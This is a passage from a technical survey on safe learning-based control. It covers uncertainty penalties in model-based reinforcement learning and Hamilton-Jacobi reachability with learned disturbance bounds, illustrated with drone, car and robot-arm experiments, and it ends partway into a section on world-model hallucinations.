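The idea goes back to *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996), which considered systems that must avoid catastrophic failures while still learning. Researchers then commonly assumed that a learning agent should explore aggressively, but Schneider studied how to limit exploration. His method combined a regression model that estimates its own uncertainty with dynamic programming, which computes good actions by working backwards from their later results. He demonstrated it on a simulated four-dimensional problem.

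In 2017, Kahn and colleagues penalized uncertainty in the planning objective of a robot learning to avoid collisions. A robot has to experience some collisions to learn what causes them, so their planner moved it slowly in unfamiliar surroundings to limit the damage from a crash, and sped up as its predictions became more certain. They tested the method on a real quadcopter and a radio-controlled car.

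Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, brought the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Both train a policy inside the learned model instead of planning at run time. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from the reward at every simulated step. In its experiments, the score was the largest noise estimate of any ensemble member, which, as described earlier, can miss disagreement between members. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends the simulated run in an artificial state with a very low reward if the ensemble members disagree by more than a threshold.

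### Penalties for noise and for unpredictable terrain

RAZER, a planner by Vlastelica and colleagues, penalizes aleatoric uncertainty but rewards epistemic uncertainty, so that the agent visits places where data is missing. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, and strong gusts of wind sometimes hit the shortest one. A PETS-style planner without the noise penalty reached the goal in 58% of runs, while RAZER reached it in up to 96% as the weight of the penalty increased.

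The comparison planner failed because it detected a risk only if one of its particles fell. If a plan has a 5% chance of a fall, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 particles falls. RAZER reads the noise directly from the ensemble's variance estimates, so it can detect the risk without sampling a fall. Both planners used a model trained on data from all parts of the map, so the test measured caution about wind, not about unfamiliar ground. In another test, RAZER learned to slide a box across a table instead of lifting it where the gripper was unreliable, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of runs. The planner in that test used copies of the simulator instead of a learned model, so errors in a learned model could not affect the result.

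Off-road driving provides a direct comparison of soft and hard costs. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, drove a simulated Land Rover over rough ground with a five-member ensemble and a variant of MPPI that compared 5,000 sequences, each 3.5 seconds long. The vehicle's model received a height map of the terrain. The combined cost for each predicted step was

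$$1000\,u + 10{,}000 \text{ if } u > 0.15.$$

The soft penalty is 150 just below the threshold, and the total penalty jumps to over 10,000 just above it, as much as for a collision with the edge of the track. A planner that ignored uncertainty drove over high bumps and eventually overturned. With the soft penalty alone, the vehicle avoided some of these bumps but still drove over the largest one. With both the soft penalty and the threshold penalty, it slowed down and went around.

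| Charge for uncertainty | Average roll rate (rad/s) | Highest roll rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 2.46 |
| Soft penalty | 0.33 | 2.06 |
| Soft penalty and hard cost | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Hard cost only, threshold 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.60 |

The soft penalty lowered the highest roll rate but slightly raised the average compared with no penalty. The hard penalty with a low threshold kept the vehicle steadiest on average, but the vehicle still drove over one unavoidable bump, because even a penalty of 10,000 does not stop a planner that has no option with a lower penalty. The uncertainty score mixed noise with disagreement. Kim, Mun and colleagues chose this deliberately, since either is a reason to prefer another route. In a stop trigger, this mixture could cause needless stops.

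### Weights that adjust themselves

A weight that suits one task may be far too low or too high for another. MUARL, a 2026 planner described in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts its weights automatically. It penalizes two quantities separately, the predicted safety cost and the model's uncertainty, and each has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. In the standard update,

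$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(u - u_{\max})\big),$$

the weight rises when uncertainty exceeds its limit $u_{\max}$ and falls when there is room to spare. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast.

In the delivery example, suppose the weight starts at 3, with a limit of 4 and a step size of 1. The robot picks plan B, whose uncertainty exceeds the limit by 2, so the weight rises to 5. It then picks plan A, whose uncertainty is 3 below the limit, so the weight falls to 2 and the robot returns to plan B. A smaller step would slow the swings, but this kind of rule controls only the average uncertainty over many plans and does not guarantee that each plan stays within the limit.

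MUARL also replaces the ensemble with evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts both the next state and how much evidence supports that prediction. In the usual regression version, the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by an evidence count $\nu$. If the noise variance is 4, a count of 100 gives an epistemic variance of 0.04, and a count of 1 gives 4. The method needs only one pass through the network, which saves time when a planner has to score hundreds of sequences. But $\nu$ is a network output, not an actual count of recordings, so it can be wrong far from the data.

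In a simulated driving task, MUARL's uncertainty estimates detected out-of-distribution situations markedly better than ensembles. On navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tests, MUARL's variants met the safety limits more often than the compared methods and performed about as well on the task itself. It is uncertain whether such results carry over to other world models. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, note that ensemble uncertainty has been useful in models that predict a robot's own measurements, such as joint positions, but that its behaviour in latent models is largely unexplored.

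### Constraints that direct the search

In a sampling planner, a constraint only sorts or filters sequences that the planner has already drawn. Younger's study instead tested successive convexification, in which the constraint helps direct the search. This method replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current plan, finds the best plan for this simpler problem under the constraints, and repeats these steps around the new plan, up to 40 times.

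The constraint concerned danger and not uncertainty. A network estimated the distance from each latent state to the nearest hazard. With $h$ for that distance minus a safety margin, every planned step had to satisfy

$$h(\hat s_{t+1}) \ge 0.95\, h(\hat s_t).$$

A robot could thus use up at most 5% of its remaining distance in one step, and at most 40% over the usual horizon of ten steps. Younger trained the models on recordings and tested the planners on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. An episode ended at the first violation.

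In the main comparison, the new planner violated the constraint in 21% of 240 episodes, against 25% for both MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which had the same computing time and drew 128 times as many sequences. The difference could easily be due to chance. Across all six models with a ten-step horizon, the advantage disappeared, and the new planner's violation rate was 0.1 percentage points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than the cross-entropy method's. The starting plan had a much larger effect. The new planner began its search from a small MPPI sample, and it failed in 58% of episodes when it began from its own previous plan instead. Successive convexification only improves a plan locally, so a search that starts on the wrong side of a hazard may never find the way around it.

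The study better supports using the constraint as a stop trigger. With a safety margin of at least 10 cm, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that broke the constraint in the model. A violation followed within ten steps of about 1 in 30 plans that broke the constraint, compared with about 1 in 2,000 plans that met it. Stopping at every plan that broke the constraint would therefore have given warning of nearly all violations, but most stops would have come when no violation was about to happen. Some of those cases may have been real dangers that the robot escaped by replanning. Younger's planner had no fallback for these cases, and he proposes adding one.

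If successive convexification settles on a plan that still breaks the constraint, there is probably no acceptable plan nearby. A sampler's failure is less informative because it may only mean that the sampler drew too few sequences. The convexification result still applies only to the learned model, and it doesn't rule out acceptable plans further away. The method is also slow, taking 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per planning step at the ten-step horizon. A car at 10 m/s travels 4 to 7 m in that time.

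### When less uncertainty means more danger

All uncertainty penalties rest on the assumption that plans with more reliable forecasts are usually safer. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found a case in which they were not. A simulated robot with a laser range sensor had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Without a penalty, it collided in 26% of 200 episodes. With a penalty on the model's uncertainty, the collision rate was 30% at a weight of 1 and 34% at a weight of 5. Each rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the evidence that the penalty didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it increased collisions.

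Wang's explanation is that the model was often least certain in open areas with little data, while obstacles the robot had already observed were easy to predict. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was about zero. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open but unfamiliar space and into predictable corridors that contained obstacles.

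Penalizing danger directly worked much better. At the same weight, a penalty for coming close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%, and one based on the predicted time to a collision cut them to 11%. A small network cut them to 14%, but it has to be trained on records of earlier collisions. All of these penalties still require a dynamics model, because the planner has to predict where the robot will be before it can measure the distance to an obstacle.

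Wang limits the finding to systems that observe only part of their surroundings and face sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe. He reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks. His robot could also measure the danger directly, which made uncertainty a poor substitute. A planner may have nothing better than uncertainty for dangers that no sensor detects and nobody has listed. Wang recommends first checking on labelled examples whether the uncertainty score rises before real failures.

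### Timidity and missing data

When Vlastelica and colleagues raised the noise penalty far enough, their agent became so cautious that it moved only slowly and its reward fell. Caution was more helpful in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024), which enlarges a model's uncertainty estimates to match its measured errors. A simulated vehicle using this method slowed down where its model was wrong, avoided more collisions and reached its goal more often. The planning horizon had to be long enough to keep the vehicle from speeding into a state where a collision was inevitable, but short enough that accumulated uncertainty didn't make every path look unsafe.

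Extra caution can make an agent less safe. On the easier of Younger's two tasks, widening the safety margin from zero to 50 cm cut violations from 57% to 7%, although the reward fell to about a third of its peak. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% at a margin of 10 or 20 cm, then rose to 43% at 50 cm. At 50 cm, the planner chose a plan that broke the constraint in 26% of steps, compared with 0% when there was no margin. The robot had too little room to satisfy the constraint, and it kept driving because it had no fallback.

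A penalty on uncertainty can also keep the model uncertain, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar places collects no data there. Frauenknecht and colleagues reply that the region in which the model is reliable grows as data accumulates, so the restrictions loosen over time. They cite a small unicycle robot that learned to race on real hardware with the help of Infoprop and, after 11 minutes of driving, clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller. But the region grows only in or near places the agent visits, so a strict limit can still leave an isolated area permanently unexplored.

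RAZER's bonus for epistemic uncertainty addresses this directly, but it sends the agent where its forecasts are worst. Kim, Mun and colleagues separate exploration from avoiding uncertainty. Their vehicle first sought out ensemble disagreement on a large open area, where human supervisors took over before it got into danger, and only afterwards used the same ensemble to avoid uncertainty. A version that also sought out uncertainty from noise improved at first, but after 100 rounds of training it completed fewer laps of a test track, probably because it kept collecting data on ordinary driving.

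Other designs relax the caution gradually. SPOWL adjusts its safety threshold as the agent learns, so the agent takes more risk later in training. When its ensemble is uncertain, ELVIS scores a plan less on the distant part of the predicted run and more on a learned estimate of future reward. This avoids penalizing a plan for vague predictions about its last steps, but also gives less weight to a danger that appears only in those steps.

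A pessimistic planner can still perform well, at least where nothing dangerous can happen. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Evers used a planner that lowers its estimates of future reward when models disagree. It beat the previous best results on two difficult sets of simulated control tasks. These tasks measure skill rather than safety, and Evers applied the pessimism when training the planner's estimates, so the results do not show that a robot would remain as capable under a hard limit on uncertainty.

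For a deployed agent, the best option may be to defer to an operator. If the delivery robot stops at the edge of the courtyard and an operator steers it across, the recording provides the data the model lacked. The next forecast for plan B can then be more certain, even though the robot has never crossed on its own.

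## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a learned bound on model error

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability tests whether an agent could still avoid danger if its model were somewhat wrong. A penalty on uncertainty doesn't show this; it only makes uncertain plans less attractive. Reachability analysis assumes that the model's error stays within a stated bound and always takes the most harmful value within it. A state counts as safe only if the best available actions avoid the failure set even then. Which states count as safe therefore depends on the bound, which engineers can either guess in advance or learn from data.

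### The closest approach to failure

Let $\ell(s)$ be the agent's margin to the failure set in state $s$, with negative values inside the set. For the car approaching a traffic queue, this margin is the distance $d$. The next state depends on the action $a$ and on a disturbance $w$, which stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind or worn brakes. The set $W(s)$ contains the disturbances possible in state $s$. The safety value $V(s)$ is again the smallest margin ahead under the best actions, but now with the worst allowed disturbance at each step.

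The computation works backwards. With no steps left to examine, the value is the current margin, so $V_0(s) = \ell(s)$. With one more step,

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{w \in W(s)} V_n\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner part finds the action with the best worst-case outcome, and the outer minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the smallest future margin. The computer repeats this update for all states until the values stop changing.

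Suppose the car is 8 m from the queue at 10 m/s, its brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s², and each step lasts one second. After one step of full braking, the car is 0.5 m from the queue at 5 m/s. After the second, it would come to a standstill at −2 m, so it hits the queue. The recursion gives $V_0 = 8$, $V_1 = 0.5$ and $V_2 = -2$, after which the value no longer changes. Stopping the recursion after one step would label the initial state safe, even though the car cannot avoid a collision.

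States with $V \ge 0$ form the safe set, and from states with $V < 0$ the agent cannot be sure of avoiding failure. Some papers use the opposite sign convention. Robots that rely on cameras can apply the same recursion to latent states, as in *CrossSafe* (2026).

In continuous time, let $F(s,a,w)$ be the rate at which the state changes. The recursion then becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

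$$0 = \min\Big\{\ell(s) - V(s,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}(s,t) + \max_a \min_{w \in W(s)} \nabla V(s,t) \cdot F(s,a,w)\Big\},$$

with $V(s,T) = \ell(s)$ at the end of the horizon, $T$. The gradient $\nabla V$ describes how strongly the value responds to each state variable, so $\nabla V \cdot F$ is the rate at which the value changes as the agent moves. If the first term is zero, the margin is at its smallest now. If the second is zero, the value stays constant under the best action and the worst disturbance, and the smallest margin may still lie ahead.

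The equation also supplies the fallback policy, which in each state takes the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of $V$. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let any controller run while $V$ is positive, even an untrained one, and switch to the fallback when $V$ reaches zero. If the bound is correct, the system never leaves the safe set.

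### Brakes of uncertain strength

Suppose engineers know only that the car's brakes deliver at least $b$. The worst disturbance is the weakest braking allowed, so the value is

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If full braking delivers a deceleration of $\beta$, the value changes at the rate $v(\beta/b - 1)$. It stays constant if the brakes are as weak as assumed, rises if they are stronger and falls if they are weaker. The table shows what happens at 10 m/s if $\beta$ is 5 m/s².

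| Assumed minimum braking | Distance at which the trigger fires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | Car stops 2.5 m before the queue |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | Car stops exactly at the queue |
| 5.5 m/s² | 9.1 m | Car hits the queue at about 3 m/s |

The cautious bound makes the car brake 2.5 m earlier than necessary at 10 m/s and 10 m earlier at 20 m/s. The optimistic bound makes it crash at a speed of $v\sqrt{1 - \beta/b}$. If the bound is 10% too high, the car crashes at 30% of its original speed, which is 3 m/s if it was traveling at 10 m/s and 6 m/s if it was traveling at 20 m/s.

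With the optimistic bound, $V$ initially falls by about 0.9 m per second during full braking, which could not happen if the bound were right. But the car brakes fully only after the trigger has fired, when it has no room left, so this evidence against the bound comes too late to be useful.

### Learning the bound from flight data

Fisac and colleagues developed a method that learns the bound while the system runs, and tested it on quadrotors (drones with four rotors). Their model had two state variables, height and vertical speed. It predicted vertical acceleration from motor thrust and gravity, and an unknown disturbance $w(s)$ covered the rest. The method works as follows:

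1. Measure the drone's acceleration and subtract the model's prediction. The remainder is a measurement of the disturbance at that height and speed.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these measurements.
3. Set $W(s)$ to the predicted mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so that it contains the disturbance with 95% probability.
4. Solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid of heights and speeds, and store $V$ and the fallback policy in a table.
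5. Collect more data under the switching rule, then repeat.

More flights narrow the interval, which can enlarge the safe set and let the drone fly closer to the floor and ceiling. The method treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, which suits a constant airflow better than random gusts. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements count less.

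One flight tested the switch alone, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and a learning controller whose weights were all zero. The drone immediately fell. At the edge of the safe set, the fallback applied full thrust, and the drone levelled off just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could climb by itself, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the prescribed path. The drone never crashed, but the frequent interventions slowed its learning, because data collected under the fallback contained little information about the learning controller's own commands.

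Another flight included the learned bound. After ten seconds of data collection, the computer took about two seconds to produce a new safe set. The set was too large because the Gaussian process had too few measurements and its intervals were too narrow, like the 5.5 m/s² in the braking example.

### Checking the bound against new measurements

A Gaussian process is slow to correct such overconfidence because its variance depends on where measurements were taken, not on their values. A surprising measurement therefore shifts the predicted mean without widening the interval, unless engineers also refit the kernel. Fisac and colleagues refit it only when they recomputed the safe set.

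Between these updates, a separate check calculates the probability, given all measurements so far, that the disturbance in the current state lies inside the interval used to compute the safe set. Right after an update, this probability is 95%. If it drops below a threshold, the fallback takes over even if $V$ is still positive. The experiments used a simplified version that kept the old standard deviation. In that version, the probability falls to 83% if new data shift the mean by one standard deviation and to 48% if the shift is two. A threshold close to 95% triggers the fallback over small deviations, while a low one lets the drone keep flying on a bound that may be wrong.

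In the flight with the oversized safe set, measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the interval. The check triggered the fallback several times and kept the drone away from the floor. A new bound based on 20 seconds of data produced a smaller safe set, and the check did not trigger the fallback again.

Fisac and colleagues then tested a new disturbance. A lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which comfortably covered the model's normal errors. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, pointed at the drone from the side and slightly upwards. The drone needed extra effort to hold its position, which disturbed its vertical motion, especially near the floor. It struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check, the fallback took over as soon as the measurements were inconsistent with the bound, and the drone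 avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The drone had the same bound and fallback in both cases, so the check probably made the difference, although the comparison is a demonstration rather than a measurement of how often the check works. It also helped that the airflow grew stronger gradually as the drone descended. Fisac and colleagues derived how long a bound that is valid now must remain valid:

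$$\Delta t = \frac{m}{(L_w + L_W)\,C}.$$

Here $m$ is the distance from the current disturbance to the edge of its bound, $L_w$ and $L_W$ limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change with the state, and $C$ limits how fast the state changes over time. Suppose, counting only changes in height, that $m$ is 0.5 m/s², the disturbance and bound together change by at most 1 m/s² per metre, and the drone moves at 1 m/s. The bound then holds for at least half a second. At the edge of a patch of ice, $L_w$ is so large that the guaranteed time is almost zero.

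The check detects when a disturbance is outside the bound, but not whether it is dangerous. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) repeated the fan scenario in simulation, with wind that pushed the drone upwards. The drone retreated into a smaller region because the wind exceeded its bound. Once it had learned the new bound, it could descend again, since the wind was helping it stay off the floor. Measurement noise also made the drone retreat occasionally before there was any wind.

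Such a retreat can work because the drone can stay safe even if the bound is wrong in some states. For example, if the bound is right in every state where $V$ equals 0.5, the fallback can keep the drone in the region where $V \ge 0.5$, however wrong the bound is outside. Relying on this requires knowing the probability that the bound holds along the whole edge of the region. The numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points at a time, so in their experiments they checked only the current state. That check ensures only that the fallback probably won't lower $V$ at that moment.

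### A bound that holds in every state at once

A 95% interval for each state separately doesn't guarantee 95% coverage along a whole path to safety, which may pass through many states. If the errors in 20 states were independent, all 20 intervals would be correct only 36% of the time. Errors in neighbouring states are usually similar, which raises this probability.

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide the bound must be to hold everywhere at once. The dynamics enter the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only through the Hamiltonian, $\max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot F$. If a method never overestimates the Hamiltonian, it never labels an unsafe state safe. Oh and colleagues calculate a cautious value for it from a Gaussian process fitted to the full dynamics, so they need no prior model.

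The test used a simulated system with two state variables and 100 noise-free measurements. For 90% confidence at a single combination of state and action, the bound had to extend 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. Covering all 15,129 combinations on the grid at once required 4.7, and a formula that also covers the points between them gave 6.5. Widening the bound from 4.7 to 6.5 standard deviations reduced the share of the true safe set that the method recovered from 75% to 63%. An agent using either result would stop needlessly in the safe states it leaves out. An older method, which assumes a single limit on how sharply the dynamics can change, recovered only 51%.

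The confidence level assumes that the kernel describes the real dynamics. In this test it did, because Oh and colleagues drew the dynamics at random from the same Gaussian process. They also used 50 measurements to test a system that did not come from a Gaussian process. The method recovered 92% of the true safe set with a kernel for smooth functions and 57% with one for rougher functions, and included no unsafe states in either case. However, the bound can be too narrow if the real dynamics are much rougher than the kernel implies.

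### Why grids fail in high dimensions

A grid method computes $V$ for every combination of state values. With 50 values per variable, a drone described by its height and vertical speed needs 2,500 grid points. A model with ten variables, which also covers sideways motion and tilt, needs about $10^{17}$. At the millisecond per point that Herbert and colleagues estimate, the computation would take about three million years. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five variables. Very coarse grids have reached seven, but numerical errors then build up quickly.

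Herbert and colleagues kept the grid and reduced the computation in three ways. They split the ten-variable drone model into a four-variable part for each of the two horizontal directions and a two-variable part for height. When the bound changed, they started the recursion from the old value function instead of from $\ell$ (warm-starting). They also solved each problem on a coarse grid first and then refined the result. Splitting the model reduced the time for an update to 3.1 hours, warm-starting to 22 minutes, and the coarse grid to 2 minutes. In a full simulation, where the computer was also running other tasks, updates took 3.3 minutes on average.

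These methods weaken the guarantee little beyond the approximation error of any grid. Earlier proofs show that a warm-started computation ends with either the exact safe set or one that is too small. The split is exact only if the parts do not influence each other, which for this drone requires small tilt angles. Many systems can't be split this way. The drone also has to wait for each update inside a region where the old bound still holds. A three-minute wait may be possible for a hovering drone but is impossible for a car that has just driven onto a wet road.

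### Neural approximations

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs $V$. Correct values of $V$ are not available for training in high dimensions, so Bansal and Tomlin used the equation itself. They inserted the network's output and its gradients into the right-hand side at random states and times, and trained the network to bring the result close to zero. They also trained it to match $V = \ell$ at the end of the horizon, because otherwise a useless constant function could satisfy the equation. Training started at the end of the horizon and gradually moved back in time. The network used sine activation functions, since more common designs represented the gradients poorly and had errors about ten times as large.

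On a standard pursuit problem with two vehicles and three state variables, the network misclassified 0.43% of the state space after 16 hours of training. Training took 20 hours for a problem with three vehicles and nine variables, so tripling the number of variables added 25% to the training time. A ten-variable problem, in which two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road, took 25 hours. The nine-variable solution also revealed dangers that an analysis of each pair of vehicles had missed. In some positions, a pursuer could force the other two vehicles to collide even though either could have escaped alone.

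Using the network loses the guarantee, because it satisfies the equation only approximately, and only at the sampled points. Even an error of 0.43% is significant, since the wrong labels lie mostly near the edge of the safe set, where the trigger's accuracy matters most. For the problems with nine and ten variables, there was no grid solution to measure the error against. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make guarantees difficult.

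Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that such errors can make the safe set too large or too small, so the network may wrongly label a rare arrangement of obstacles safe without warning. They train the network so that its remaining errors tend to make the safe set too small. On a ten-variable drone model, this led to markedly fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with.

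Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, prevents the network by design from labeling a collision with a known obstacle safe. The value can never exceed the current margin $\ell$, so it equals $\ell$ minus a nonnegative correction, and the network learns only the correction. For the car, the correction is $v^2/2b$. Even if the network wrongly outputs zero, the value is still $d$, which is negative inside the queue. However, the network can still label a state safe when a collision has become unavoidable.

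Networks can also learn $V$ by reinforcement learning, which usually gives less weight to the distant future. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, show that this discounting breaks the guarantee even before network errors come in. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and without a disturbance, the recursion becomes

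$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s),\, \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}.$$

In the earlier braking example, the car goes from 8 m to 0.5 m and then to −2 m. With $\gamma = 0.8$, these three states have values of 0.4, −1.5 and −2. The first value is positive even though a collision is already certain.

Li and colleagues therefore test the finished network with an exact optimization program. It searches for any action that the network labels safe even though the agent is already violating a constraint or the next state would have no action labelled safe. If it finds none, the safe set is proven. They proved safe sets this way for four small systems, whose networks had three to six inputs. An ordinary network ended with an empty safe set on all four. The proof covers errors in the network but not in the equations of motion, which the program assumes are correct.

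For larger systems, a statistical test is more practical. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, derive probabilistic corrections for a learned safe set after training. For example, if 3,000 randomly chosen states from the set are all safe in simulation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of the set's states are unsafe. But an agent does not visit states at random and may spend much of its time near the edge of the set, where errors are most likely. Adaptive conformal filtering instead adjusts the safety margin during operation.

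### One value function for many road conditions

Even a perfect value function becomes wrong when the road changes. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, therefore trained one network for many conditions. Its inputs are the car's eight state variables, the shape of the track ahead, the road's friction coefficient and the strength of the disturbance to allow for. When the road becomes slippery, the car can use a new friction value without recomputing the value function.

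The shield compares 129 possible actions at every step. Among those that keep the predicted value from falling too fast, it applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a learned fallback takes over. In simulation, a deliberately poor driving controller left the track in every run. With the shield and the correct friction value, it stayed on the track in every run, including on 11 tracks that were not in the training data. On those 11 tracks, the car was less than 1% slower than with networks trained specifically for them.

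The shield's assumed friction coefficient has to be close to the true one. When the true coefficient was 0.92, errors of about 0.1 caused no failures. The car left the track in 43% of runs when the shield assumed 0.2 too much friction, in 40% when it assumed 0.2 too little, and in about 90% when the error was 0.3 in either direction. On a more slippery road, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating friction was far worse than underestimating it. The car left the track in 73% of runs when the shield assumed 0.2 too much friction and in 17% when it assumed 0.2 too little.

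A low friction estimate is reliably cautious only if the worst-case calculation also includes the higher values. In the earlier example, the calculation covered every braking strength above the minimum, so underestimating the brakes only made the car stop early. Here the shield assumed a single friction value that was too low, and its cautious commands could take the car off the track when the tyres gripped better than expected.

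In October 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported tests with a full-size electric car on a closed course. A professional driver tried to steer out of a marked corridor, and the shield intervened 84% of the time. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres. Its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, but the corridor test did not account for the car's width. When a computer drove, lap times on the oval course differed by only 3.1% across three networks: one trained on the test tracks, one trained on other tracks, and one trained on other tracks and then adjusted with local data.

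Sahin and colleagues treat their learned safe set as uncertified. Statistical corrections usually apply to one set of dynamics and constraints, and extending them to a continuous range of roads takes further work. The tests on the real car also covered only small friction errors. All sessions were on dry pavement with a friction coefficient of about 0.92, and the assumed values ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, failures began at 0.72 and 1.12, which the team did not try on the car.

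## Reachability inside a learned world model

The drones and cars in the reachability experiments had states made up of known quantities, such as height and speed, and engineers could write the margin to the failure set as a formula. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, its cameras do not show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and nobody has a formula for the distance to a spill. A person can still tell from an image whether sweets have spilled. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used such judgements to apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to camera images. Its latent safety filter is a shield that computes safety values for the latent states of a world model.

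### Learning the failure set from labelled images

Building and using the filter takes four steps:

1. Record the robot's images and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them. The model's encoder turns each image into a latent state $z$.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe images and negative for failed ones.
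3. Learn the safety value $V(z)$ and a fallback policy from simulated runs inside the world model.
4. During operation, predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to, and switch to the fallback if its value is not above a small threshold.

The classifier's output $\ell(z)$ replaces the margin to the failure set. The training penalty is $\max(0, \delta - \ell(z))$ for a safe image and $\max(0, \delta + \ell(z))$ for a failed one. The penalty is zero once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least $\delta$, so the classifier learns which side of the boundary a state is on but little about its distance from the boundary.

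The third step uses the discounted safety recursion, with the world model in place of the equations of motion. Researchers call this working "in imagination" because the robot never moves. A latent state can have hundreds of numbers, too many to solve the recursion on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues solved it approximately by reinforcement learning. Each simulated run started from a recorded image. In their simplest experiment, runs ended after 25 steps, before they could drift too far from the data.

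That experiment used a Dubins car, a standard test vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the filter received an image and the car's heading. Compared with an exact grid solution, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a version given the car's true position. When the world model was trained on data without right turns, the filter labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, which would cause needless stops.

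The filter can also activate before a failure is visible. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Across 50 starts, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. On the real robot, a deliberately poor control policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. A good policy lost one sweet in total, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

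The same filter worked on bags of different colours but failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. With one of them, the fallback took over before the spill but could not prevent it, probably because the encoder encoded the new bags much like the old ones, while the dynamics model had no data on how they moved. Nakamura and colleagues stress that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include failures.

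A new kind of failure also normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter for many possible failure sets. At run time, the user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, and the failure set is all latent states sufficiently similar to it.

### Hallucinated safe futures

A world model can predict a safe outcome for a fatal action. Seo and colleagues show this with a Dubins car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers simulated a drive into it, the model predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place. Such predictions, called hallucinations, look plausible because a generative world model tends to produce familiar scenes even from unfamiliar inputs.

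Suppose a car's margins over the next three steps are 3, 1 and −2, whatever it does. The safety value is the smallest margin, −2, so the trigger should fire immediately. If the model wrongly predicts a third margin of 4 for just one course of action, the safety value becomes 1 and the trigger does not fire, because the recursion assumes that the agent will take the best available action. The fallback policy learns from the same simulated runs, so it may steer towards the hazard.

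### Measuring disagreement between predicted distributions

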